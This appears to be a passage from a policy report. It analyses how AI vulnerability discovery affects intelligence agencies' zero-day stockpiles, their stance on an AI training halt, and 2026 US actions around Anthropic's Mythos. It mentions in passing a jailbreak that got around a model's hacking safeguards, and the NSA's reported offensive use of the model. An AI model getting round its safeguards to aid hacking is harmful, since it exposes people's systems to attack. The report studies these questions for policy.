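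Garrity also found mismatches between Anthropic's own lists, which is why the table has two numbers for patches. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has some interest in showing that other people's data needs checking, but the mismatches are in Anthropic's published figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier also said there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release details.

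Firefox is the clearest case of a software maker using an AI model to remove flaws in bulk. Mozilla found 271 flaws this way, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. The Firefox sample in the study by Herr and colleagues had 472 flaws from about five years, all high or critical, whereas the 271 may include less serious ones.

How much that would hurt an agency with secret Firefox flaws depends on how many flaws there were to find. Suppose the agency held ten, and Mozilla's 271 were a random sample of everything findable. The agency would lose about three of its ten if Firefox had 1,000 findable flaws, but probably none if it had 10,000. Nobody knows the real number, which is the main reason a large count of AI findings doesn't translate directly into a shorter average life for secret flaws.

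There is a little direct evidence of collisions. Garrity found 18 flaws on Anthropic's list that had been patched before Anthropic reported them. That is equal to about 9 percent of the 202 flaws listed as fixed, in under five months. Someone else may have found those flaws, or a programmer may have removed some by accident. Garrity expects more such cases while Anthropic's other findings are pending.

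### Why a known flaw stays useful

An agency can keep using a flaw after a model finds it, until someone checks and reports the finding, the maker writes a patch, and the target installs it.

In 2026 most AI findings were stuck early in this sequence. By 22 May, makers had patched about 14 percent of the high or critical open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. The Cloud Security Alliance's broader count for the same date is 97 patches for 1,596 reported findings. Some of the delay was normal, since Anthropic's policy usually gives maintainers 90 days and many of the reports were recent. Anthropic also thought its count missed some patches released without an announcement. But several maintainers, who are often volunteers, said they had no capacity left, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Even if the dashboard's later figure of 421 patches is right, makers had patched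 only 1.6 percent of everything Anthropic had found.

Unpatched findings are a kind of stockpile too. In May Anthropic was holding 827 confirmed high or critical flaws that it hadn't yet reported, more than ten times Healey's estimate of the US government's stockpile. Most weren't finished exploits, but an agency that got the list would have many flaws to build exploits from.

Delays in patching also limit how short the average life of a flaw can get. In the formula above, $L$ is the time until a defender finds the flaw plus the time until a patch reaches the target. Suppose each takes six months. If AI finds every flaw on the first day, the average life falls from a year to six months, and only faster patching can shorten it further.

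The floor varies a lot between products. RAND found that makers released minor updates every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems, so an agency that mostly attacks phones has more to fear from AI than one that attacks power stations. Companies that fix their own code can move much faster than volunteers. Anthropic counted more than 2,100 patches in the first three weeks of a product that lets businesses scan and repair their own software.

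Some flaws remain usable for years after developers fix them. Chainguard found that a large share of the flaws discovered by AI affected only old versions of programs. Developers had fixed the current version, sometimes years earlier, but nobody had published a warning, so security scanners didn't flag the old versions that many organisations were still running. The first 50 or so flaws that Chainguard chose to disclose were all of this kind. An agency could use such flaws against a target that believes it is up to date.

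A known flaw is still less useful to an agency than a secret one. Defenders can watch for attacks on it, rivals can use it, and the agency can't plan a long operation around it. Delays in installing patches also help the agency little against careful targets, which patch quickly.

### Does AI find the flaws that agencies hold?

The flaws in a stockpile have survived years of searching by people and older automatic tools. Some may involve mistakes that models are also bad at spotting. Herr and colleagues note that the NSA is known for its mathematicians and may hold an unusual number of flaws in encryption. A model that is very good at finding memory errors could find thousands of them without finding any of those encryption flaws.

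The public counts also lean towards open-source code, while the private group's exploits were mostly for closed products. But the makers of closed products have their source code, and many have access to Mythos. Microsoft has said that its batches of patches will keep growing for some time. This threatens an agency's stock of old Windows flaws, which it may have had to find without the source code that Microsoft's model can read.

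Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, found from disclosure and exploitation statistics that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation, as well as the types of flaws found. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that the AI-discovered flaws were more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine over a network. Agencies value such flaws highly, so this is some evidence of a growing overlap between the flaws AI finds and those agencies hold. But the statistics only cover flaws that were disclosed or caught in use, so they can't show how many secret ones agencies have lost.

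Flaws that an agency finds with AI may be the least likely in its stockpile to stay secret. Herr and colleagues counted two parties finding the same flaw with the same tool as rediscovery, and argued that a widely available tool makes this more likely. If the NSA and Microsoft run similar models on the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws. A flaw that a specialist found by hand in 2019, and that every current model misses, might stay secret longer than hundreds of newer ones, though the next model could find it.

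### A service with the best models

For a service with access to the best models, AI probably increases the supply of flaws by a larger factor than it shortens their lives. Chainguard says that in a six-hour run on one open-source project, Mythos helped it validate more than a dozen flaws, most of which would let an attacker run code without logging in. That is more than Healey thought the whole US government kept each year after 2014. This is Chainguard's account of its own work, and turning a flaw into a dependable exploit takes longer than finding it. Still, if the service could add flaws just ten times as fast as before, that would offset the fall from 6.9 years to one in the illustration and leave it with a stockpile of 100.

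The flaws in that stockpile would turn over quickly. The service would need people to check findings and keep exploits working, and Glasswing shows how soon those people become the bottleneck. But the service could also run new models on the products it has exploits for, to learn which of its secrets others were likely to find soon, and use or disclose those first.

Its advantage would be smallest against software such as Firefox, whose makers have the same models and patch quickly. It would be larger against products whose makers lack those models, and against old equipment that nobody maintains.

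### A service without them

A service without good models loses flaws as other people find them and can't replace them any faster. In the illustration, its stockpile falls from 69 to 32 in a year and eventually to ten. It could buy more exploits, but it would compete with other customers in the same position, possibly at higher prices. It could also rely more on flaws that already have patches.

The decline may be much slower than that, because makers are patching so few of the flaws AI finds. An intelligence service that specialises in neglected products might hardly notice at first. Some services also have other sources of flaws, such as the reports that Chinese companies must send to their government.

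The gap between the two kinds of service may not last. Anthropic wrote in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos. Schneier rejects the premise that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, a service that can't get Mythos may already have a model nearly as good, and the size of its stockpile will depend mostly on how many skilled people it employs to check the model's findings.

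## Why would a security service resist a halt, and when might it want one?

Security services have a stake in whether anyone trains the next leading AI model, even if they lack the best current ones. None has publicly opposed a halt triggered by AI's cyber capability, so their likely reasons must be inferred, mostly from what officials say about AI more broadly. Former officials speak more freely, but they disagree about some of the most important facts.

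### Replacing burned flaws

A flaw is "burned" when someone else's discovery or a patch spoils it for the service that was using it. In *Anthropic Mythos*, an April 2026 essay in The Cipher Brief, the technology entrepreneur Steve Blank predicted that companies and governments would burn a great many zero-days that states have held for years, by running models like Mythos on critical software and patching the flaws they find. He expected intelligence sources to "go dark" and every service to scramble to find new ways in, probably with its own AI.

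Blank's prediction could support an argument against a halt, though his essay is about defence and doesn't discuss one. If other people's AI keeps exposing the flaws a service has stockpiled, the service needs AI at least as good to find replacements, so it should oppose anything that stops its tools from improving.

But a halt would also keep better models from the software makers, so the service would lose only the chance to get one before they did. That chance could be valuable. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Ben Buchanan, who worked on AI at the White House after writing *Nobody But Us* and now advises Anthropic, said he assumes a better system would find flaws that Mythos can't. A service that got the better system first could exploit those flaws until the software makers got it too.

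The prediction may also be too strong. Blank says some of the flaws Mythos found were "nation-state exploits built over decades", but he gives no example, and an old programming mistake looks the same whether or not a spy ever used it. He also expects county water utilities, regional hospitals and similar organisations to stay unpatched for years, which would leave many sources open. Rob Joyce, the former White House coordinator, who also led the NSA's cybersecurity work, told a Google conference in 2025 that "we suck at patching", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

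### Keeping a lead

A flaw-finding model is most useful to a service when nobody else has one as good. Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy who appeared with Buchanan, said that if only the attacker knows about a flaw, "it's pretty open season". Buchanan expects a state with such a model to use it mainly for spying and for setting up covert access in advance. He thinks a government intent on offence would keep the model secret so that nobody looked for the flaws it had found.

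Serving officials have argued publicly for keeping the American lead. In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, who oversees digital technology and AI at the Pentagon, rejected a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. But Stanley doesn't speak for an intelligence service, and a halt that also bound China wouldn't be unilateral. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, comes closer to speaking for the services. *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, "We need to stay ahead of them." Clayton was answering questions about foreign espionage, so his remark is evidence that he values the lead, but only indirectly of how he would see a halt.

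A service that values its lead may oppose a halt because it would give rivals time to catch up. The strength of that objection depends on how long the lead would last anyway, and former officials disagree about that. Joyce (2026) wrote in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* that adversaries would have the same capabilities in six to eighteen months, "certainly not longer". Buchanan was more hopeful. He said Mythos seems to have needed a huge amount of computing power, so export controls on chips should keep rivals away from it for a while, though he wouldn't guess how long.

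A third former official doubts that the lead in models matters much. Aaron Estes, who spent 25 years in defence and intelligence, said in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that a three-month gap can vanish if the other side is better at putting models to work. The same article gives estimates of three to seven months for how far Chinese open models trail the best American ones, though outsiders know less about the models that Chinese companies don't release. Theft could end the lead sooner. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had fallen behind China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

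A halt would also leave a well-funded service with part of its advantage. Withers argues that the strongest AI capabilities increasingly take a lot of computing power to run, as well as to train. An attacker can concentrate that power on one valuable target, while defenders can't afford enough to cover everything they own. The service could keep outspending its targets on computing power even if its model never improved.

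### Would China cheat?

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that Beijing wants AI arms control partly because it "intends to cheat". Dodge and Hochberg write that American companies would obey an agreement because American courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't. They add that China is behind in models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it sped up. As precedents, they cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record on arms treaties.

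An American service that accepted this would expect a halt to leave it with older tools than its Chinese counterpart. A Chinese service could reason the same way about the United States, particularly since the NSA is reportedly already using Mythos for hacking (Semafor, *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*).

Dodge and Hochberg think inspectors could hardly ever catch a cheat. The same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign, with no change in anything an inspector could count. That is a good argument against policing how people use a model, but a halt concerns training. Frontier training takes large numbers of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than how a model is used. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose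 a deal led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and leave current AI in use. They include verification because they expect the parties to distrust each other.

Dodge and Hochberg anticipate this argument and reply that computing time, model weights and engineers can't be inspected. They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the paper containing this claim, after a conversation with one of them. The claim may still be right, but it isn't testimony from experienced inspectors.

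The strict export controls they want would also require the United States to keep track of chips, yet they describe servers that allegedly left Singapore under false pretences and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought restricted chips through cloud services. If American officials can't track chips well enough to police a halt, export controls will leak too. Export controls can tolerate some leaks, though, because they are worth having even if they only slow China down, whereas one large hidden training run could defeat a halt.

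Dodge and Hochberg say that in the Versailles example, the other powers knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to respond. Better detection, which inspectors provide, would have changed little. In a halt, intelligence services would do much of the detection by watching foreign data centres and reading foreign officials' messages about them. A service might dislike the limit on its own tools but still welcome the extra work and budget.

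### What inspectors might learn

A service could also fear honest inspectors. Suppose an agency's model spent three weeks on the software of one brand of router, and that brand's main customer in the region is a certain foreign ministry. Anyone who read the model's records would learn the target and roughly where to look for the flaw. Dodge and Hochberg make a related complaint that, under past arms treaties, an unscrupulous party learned more about the other side's systems than it revealed about its own.

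A service with such records would naturally want to resist any halt that comes with inspection, for fear that inspectors would read them. But inspectors checking for new training would mostly need to visit the companies that do it, and wouldn't need an agency's records of how it uses an existing model. The fear is more justified if the agency trains models itself, perhaps on its own collection of exploits, or if it uses a company data centre where inspectors want to check training.

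### Does defence need the next model?

Most arguments for resistance come from the hacking side of an agency, but its defenders also have a reason to resist, because they need to find the flaws in their own country's systems before an enemy does. In June 2026 an unnamed American official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government networks within hours, according to L'Antidiplomatico's *La NSA perde l'accesso a uno strumento chiave di IA*. IANS Research's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) cautions that Mythos might not be able to exploit those flaws as quickly as it found them. If the next model would find more flaws, a halt would leave some of them open to an attacker who ignored the halt.

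Patching is already the bottleneck for defenders, so a better AI model could simply add to the backlog of unpatched flaws. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), under-resourced state and local agencies run some American water and power systems, and they need staff and money more than a longer list of flaws. But the next model might also help with repairs. *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes AI agents that test exploits against a working copy of a system until they have confirmed both the flaw and the fix. If better models made that reliable, a halt would deprive defenders of help with repairs as well as a few extra discoveries.

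### Evidence that only the agencies have

A service could argue that outsiders who want a halt don't know enough to judge. Some of the best evidence about what models can do is, or soon will be, secret. Representative Andy Ogles said the executive order of 2 June told three departments to develop a classified process for measuring AI's cyber capabilities (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). The NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, and its deputy director wants access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Agencies may also know how good China's unreleased models are, which bears directly on whether a halt would be wise.

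A classified test in which a model breaks into a hardened network would strengthen the case for a halt, but it would also show the agency how useful the model is. The agency would then have an interest in which results it shares and how it explains them. Congress's intelligence committees could read the results without the public seeing them, but they would still depend on the agency to tell them what to ask for.

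### When everyone else's AI is the problem

A service with an excellent model still has to worry about others who have one. *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations* (Jamison, 2026) reports that Dave Luber, another former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, warned that ransomware groups could gain access to zero-days, which used to belong mainly to states. The Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* makes a similar case about spyware vendors and about weaker states that could build their own tools instead of buying them. It also cites Google's report of the first known case of hackers using AI to discover and exploit a zero-day.

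These newcomers can attack the service's country, and they can unintentionally expose flaws in the service's stockpile. If a gang uses a zero-day against two hundred hospitals, the vendor will soon patch it, and a service that was quietly using the same flaw will lose it. Even a leading service's stockpile could shrink if this happened often enough.

According to Semafor, the best open models are less than a year behind the frontier, so without a halt criminals may have something like Mythos fairly soon. A halt would keep such a model from many people if it began before open models reached that level and also applied to their developers.

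The service's own networks are also at risk. In November 2026 the NSA's internal network for classified information went down, and the agency staggered arrival times at its headquarters. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that Clayton blamed urgent patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most websites. AI had helped find the flaws. Nobody had attacked the network, and the NSA called the trouble a "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance. Still, the outage shows that the many flaws AI finds can disrupt an intelligence agency's work even when its defenders patch them promptly. Defense One's *AI-powered cyber effects are 'moving so fast, it's scary'* (2026) reports that Dan Richard, a senior technology official at the CIA, said agencies with sensitive information should take models like Mythos seriously.

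Encryption may give a service reasons both to resist a halt and to want one. In December the NSA told agencies that run national security systems to upgrade their encryption. It called recent discoveries by AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A joint statement with two other government bodies said that the AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. But intelligence agencies also store encrypted messages that they hope to read one day. If AI found a weakness in the encryption, the NSA could read some of those messages, but its rivals could also read American secrets.

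Keith Alexander, who led the NSA from 2005 to 2014, said of the United States in March, "We live in a big glass house," and concluded that the country needs offensive capability to deter attacks (Broadband Breakfast, *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power*, 2026). But a country that vulnerable might also want fewer people to have the means to attack it.

### Would a freeze keep the leader ahead?

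A leading service might even welcome a general halt if it froze everyone in place. Suppose that AI hacking ability doubles every four months, the rate Blank uses, and that the leader is $m$ months ahead. Its ability is then

$$2^{m/4}$$

times its rival's, or about 2.8 times with a six-month lead. If both countries stop training on the same day, the ratio stays at 2.8. Suppose instead that they agree on a ceiling which the leader has already reached. The rival can keep training until it gets there too, and the ratio falls to 1 after six months. The doubling rate is only an illustration, since Blank gives no measurements for it, but the difference between a freeze and a ceiling doesn't depend on the exact rate.

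A cyber trigger could act as a freeze, if everyone must stop when the first model reaches the threshold, or as a ceiling, if only that model's developer must stop. The difference matters for Dodge and Hochberg's claim that a slowdown would favour China because China is behind. A ceiling would favour China by letting it catch up, and so would successful cheating, but a freeze that both sides obeyed would not close the gap.

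The freeze gains the leader nothing if the rival would have stayed six months behind anyway. It helps only a service that expects its lead to shrink, which describes most services if Joyce's timetable is right. Sulmeyer recalled what Israeli colleagues had told him about earlier efforts to agree on rules for cyberspace. They said a country should start negotiating while it has an advantage the other side doesn't fully see, because later everyone will have invested too much in the technology to give it up. He asked whether that moment had already passed for AI.

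American security officials' best-documented preference is for limits on other countries. Export controls, for example, let a service slow its rivals without stopping anything at home. In March, four former NSA directors, including Alexander, called for more precise export controls on chips. In February, Joshua Rudd, then the nominee to lead the NSA, told Congress that China was "aggressively" seeking advanced chips to speed up its work on AI-enhanced weapons (Chalfant 2026, *NSA pick warns of China pursuing AI chips for weapons*).

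### Four arrangements ranked

The table ranks four arrangements from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) for three kinds of agency. The rankings are this report's analysis, and no agency has published such a ranking. They assume that existing models stay in use, that most parties obey, and that the defensive agency is in the leading country and does no hacking. "Limits on others only" means that the leading country restricts its rivals' access to chips and models.

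| Arrangement | Leading service | Trailing service | Defensive agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Limits on others only | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| General halt with a security exemption | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| General halt without an exemption | 4 | 1 | 2 |

A leading service should most prefer limits on others, because it would keep improving while its rivals struggled to. Its second choice should be a general halt that exempts it. The service would carry on, while criminals and spyware vendors would get no better models and software makers would get no better at finding the flaws it stockpiles. This assumes that the service could pay for frontier training without a commercial market. If it couldn't, it would prefer no limit to an exempted halt. No limit comes third, because the service would get better models but so would everyone else. A general halt without an exemption comes last, because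 the service would give up its own improvement. A service that expected to lose its lead within months might rank this option higher, especially if the halt was a freeze.

A trailing service mainly needs to stop the leader from pulling away. Its best option is a general halt with no exemption for security services, and if the halt set a ceiling, the service could also catch up. Its second choice is no limit, because it can go on copying, stealing or downloading what others build. A halt that exempts security services ranks third, since the leader's service would keep training in secret with more chips while open models stopped improving. China might rank the exemption second, because its own AI companies could work for the state. Limits that apply only to the leader's rivals come last, because they target the trailing service.

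The defensive agency also ranks limits on others first, since software makers at home would have the best models and foreign attackers would not. A general halt without an exemption is second because it would give the agency time to work through the patches it already has. No limit is third because, although better tools should eventually help defenders, attackers would have them too during the years when much software is still unpatched. A halt with an exemption is the worst outcome, because it holds back the companies that write patches while foreign intelligence services keep improving at breaking in. An exemption that allowed governments to share their new models with software makers could move up to second.

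The clause most likely to win over an agency's hackers is therefore the one its defenders have most reason to dislike. At the NSA, both groups answer to one director, who also heads Cyber Command. Rudd defended that arrangement to senators, arguing that it makes decisions faster and accountability clearer, according to IANS's *NSA nominee urges speed, integration in US cyber defence*. A single director could also settle a dispute between the two groups over a halt before anyone outside heard of it.

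CISA, the civilian agency, could argue for defence from outside, but it is in a weak position. It has lost more than 1,000 employees since the Trump administration began, and in the spring the administration proposed cutting CISA's programmes by $700 million, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026).

### Who decides?

An agency's preference is only one of the things a government considers. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic disabled the models to comply, so the NSA lost Mythos while using it to look for flaws. It's hard to believe the NSA wanted this, and the White House may not have foreseen it. Also, while Rudd was warning about China's appetite for AI chips, the president who had nominated him planned to let Nvidia sell China one of its advanced chips.

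A president could also refuse a halt that the NSA would quietly accept, for the sake of economic growth or competition with China. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, warned against overregulating AI for similar reasons in October (Starks 2026, *National cyber director*). Or a president could accept a halt over the NSA's objections in return for something else from Beijing. Chips could easily matter more than zero-days in such a bargain. When the two governments held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation mainly wanted the United States to lift export controls (Carnegie Endowment 2026).

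## What did governments do when such models arrived in 2026?

The American government wanted the new models. The NSA reportedly had Mythos by April, while its parent department was trying to blacklist the company that makes the model. In June the president told agencies to get the best models to their staff "without delay". Also that month, a government order took two leading models out of service for more than two weeks, but it didn't restrict training. Companies came closest to a halt in 2026 by pausing some of their own training.

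The quality of the evidence varies a lot. Presidential orders are public, and some officials and companies have spoken on the record. But most of what outsiders know about the NSA's use of Mythos comes from unnamed sources, often in stories that one outlet repeats from another.

### A blacklisted supplier

Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating a $200 million contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The talks failed, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which put it in the same broad category as Huawei. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one version of the designation in March, but an appeals court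 in Washington let the blacklist stand in April.

Anthropic introduced Mythos in the middle of this dispute, giving a preview to about 40 organisations but naming only 12. Axios' *Scoop* then reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA was one of the unnamed organisations. One source said people elsewhere in the Pentagon were using the model too. The NSA didn't respond to questions, and Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment.

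The sources didn't know what the NSA was doing with Mythos. Most organisations with the preview were scanning their own systems for flaws, and the NSA may have started the same way. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* describes the agency testing its own systems first, then Microsoft's. Finding flaws in Microsoft's products would be useful for defence, because the whole government uses those products, and for attack, because so many others do too. Nothing public shows what the NSA did with any flaws it found in them, or whether it sent them through the equities process.

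Other agencies also asked whether they could use Mythos, and the White House budget office replied that it was looking into the matter. An unnamed administration official claimed in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* that "all the intel agencies use Anthropic" and that every department except the Pentagon wanted to. A second official accused the company of using "fear tactics" to win support in the government. Both officials were taking sides in an internal fight, so the claim that "all" the intelligence agencies use Anthropic may be exaggerated.

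By late April the White House was working on guidance to let agencies get around the designation. One source told Axios that the aim was to "save face and bring em back in." The White House said on the record that only the president would announce policy and that anything else was speculation. The Pentagon was still running an older version of Claude in highly sensitive systems.

In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, explained that other agencies looked for exceptions because they didn't want to be bound by the Pentagon's failed negotiation. The NSA apparently got one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* reports that the ban did not apply to the model's delivery to the agency. If that's right, the government made an exception for signals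 intelligence within weeks of banning a supplier. A halt would be a different kind of rule, but its drafters should probably expect requests for the same exception.

The evidence of access is better in Britain. Axios reports that the NSA's British counterparts have themselves said they can use Mythos through the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

### Who else should have Mythos?

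About 50 organisations had access to Mythos when Anthropic soon sought to add about 70 more companies, and the White House objected. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, and The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* summarises the story. One of the government's concerns was security, since a model that finds and exploits flaws becomes easier to misuse or steal as more people get it.

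Officials also worried about computing capacity, because scanning a large program can tie up many of the limited chips a model runs on for hours. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, and other officials reportedly believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, so new customers might slow the government's own work.

An Anthropic spokesperson denied this on the record, saying that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing with the government how to bring in more organisations. Anthropic had an obvious reason to say it could serve its customers, and neither side published figures that would settle the question.

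Fear of a queue for the chips, or of another leak of hacking tools, would explain the timing of the objection better than a wish to hoard Mythos. An agency with a stockpile of secret flaws might want as few people as possible to search for them, but it would have had more reason to object before April, when Anthropic gave the model to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies can patch far more of the flaws an intelligence agency is likely to hold than 70 later recipients could.

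The restriction also didn't last. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was expanding access from about 50 organisations to about 200, in more than 15 countries. Whether the government changed its mind or Anthropic went ahead over its objections, software makers and defenders in many countries got a tool that could expose American secrets. That is hard to reconcile with a government determined to keep Mythos for its spies.

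### Did the NSA use Mythos to attack?

In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the agency to adapt the model and advise on its use. One person close to the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for breaking into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic didn't comment.

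Several outlets repeated the story, but they relied on one newspaper's anonymous sources, so the repetition doesn't make it more certain. The Decoder writes that the agency was using the model for offensive operations, while TechRepublic writes only that it had begun exploring this. Outsiders don't seem to know whether Mythos had been used in a live operation or whether Anthropic's engineers had taken part in one.

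Even the weaker version shows that the NSA saw offensive value in the model. Having the engineers on site also suggests more than a quick trial. But they could have been helping with defence, because the NSA also protects classified government networks.

Mythos also seems to have been useful for testing classified American systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, cites an American official who said the model found the flaws during a red-team exercise, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. The test gave the government both a defensive and an offensive reason to want Mythos, since a model that gets into American classified systems can reveal flaws to fix and might also get into Chinese systems.

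### The June executive order

On 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded access, Trump signed the order that led to Gold Eagle. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also creates a way for the government to see powerful models early. It works roughly like this:

1. Agencies build a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations.
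2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The order has several parts of a cyber trigger, including a test, a threshold and an official who decides whether a model has crossed it. Crossing the threshold gives the government a first look at the model but doesn't halt anything. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

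A month of early access might be very useful to an agency. Suppose a new model can find flaws that Mythos misses in a common email server. The NSA could have up to 30 days with the model before the server's maker could run it. The order calls for conditions on how the government uses the access, but doesn't spell them out or mention offensive work. The NSA could use the month to warn the maker, build an exploit, or do both in turn.

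Security officials in the administration reportedly wanted a longer window, which would have given them more time with each new model before others got it. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) says that earlier drafts set the window at 90 days, and describes the final figure as a compromise with officials who opposed regulation. If this account is right, it is some evidence of what the security officials valued, though a longer window would also have given defenders more time to prepare. The article also notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

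### The national security memorandum

Four days later Trump signed a memorandum that bears more directly on a halt. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that do national security work. It aims to give the United States a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" and directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff without delay. Agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing rules to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to their staff.

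The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system they depend on or prevent them from using it. This requirement is probably a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, although the text names no company. Agencies must normally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, and any exception lasts at most a year.

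A halt to training would not conflict with the rule about disabling, because it would not switch off any system already in use. An agency also cannot be late in adopting a model that nobody has trained. A ban on use would conflict much more directly, because an agency that accepted one would be giving up a tool that its own president had told it to protect.

Other provisions would help an agency that wanted an exemption. The memorandum allows agencies to build AI themselves when commercial models aren't suitable, and orders a plan for secure computing centres where they could run advanced systems. Those centres might one day let an agency keep developing AI when companies had to stop, if they were large enough for training. But the memorandum describes them as supporting AI systems "operating at scale", which could mean running models without training them.

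One provision could even help enforce a halt. It tells the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting intelligence on foreign AI technology and on how other countries govern it. An agency doing that work would be well placed to notice a foreign developer breaking an agreement. However, the memorandum's stated reason for the provision is American security and competitiveness, and it doesn't mention arms control. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by early September, which could contain rules about offensive use that outsiders won't see.

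Some read the June documents as a race for capability, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, argues that together they signal a more cautious, custodial approach than the administration took at first. He has a point about the change in direction. In January 2025 Trump ordered officials to end his predecessor's measures for regulating advanced models, and by June 2026 he was asking developers to let the government examine such models before release. But the caution applies mostly to who gets a model and when, and developers remain free to build the next one.

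### The shutdown that hit the NSA

On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was the public version, with extra safeguards against hacking. The order included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

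The government gave no details in its letter. Anthropic understood that the concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration that had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports Anthropic's objection that the same standard could stop every new release in the industry. CNN learned that Amazon had raised the alarm, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (2026).

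This came six days after the memorandum on protecting agencies from being cut off by suppliers. The memorandum addressed the risk from companies and adversaries, but not from the Commerce Department. Two anonymous people told Defense One (2026) that some NSA analysts had learned they would lose access to Mythos, though the agency may have been able to keep using earlier versions under existing arrangements.

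The episode is weak evidence that the government would accept a halt even if it hurt an intelligence agency, because the department aimed the order at foreigners and Anthropic chose to comply by disabling the models for everyone. Officials may not have realised that the NSA would be affected. But it shows that the government could stop the use of a leading model within hours, over a fairly modest cyber concern, without first getting every agency to agree.

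Before the end of June, the Commerce Department first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. There were about 100 of them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET reports in *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5* that this early group also included government agencies. The department lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly told Anthropic in a letter that he did so because the company had agreed to look for and address security risks.

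The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. Gold calls this a request, while Lowyat.NET calls it an order. OpenAI complied but said it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default." By then the government had used an export control on one company and pressure on another, both times to limit who could use a finished model.

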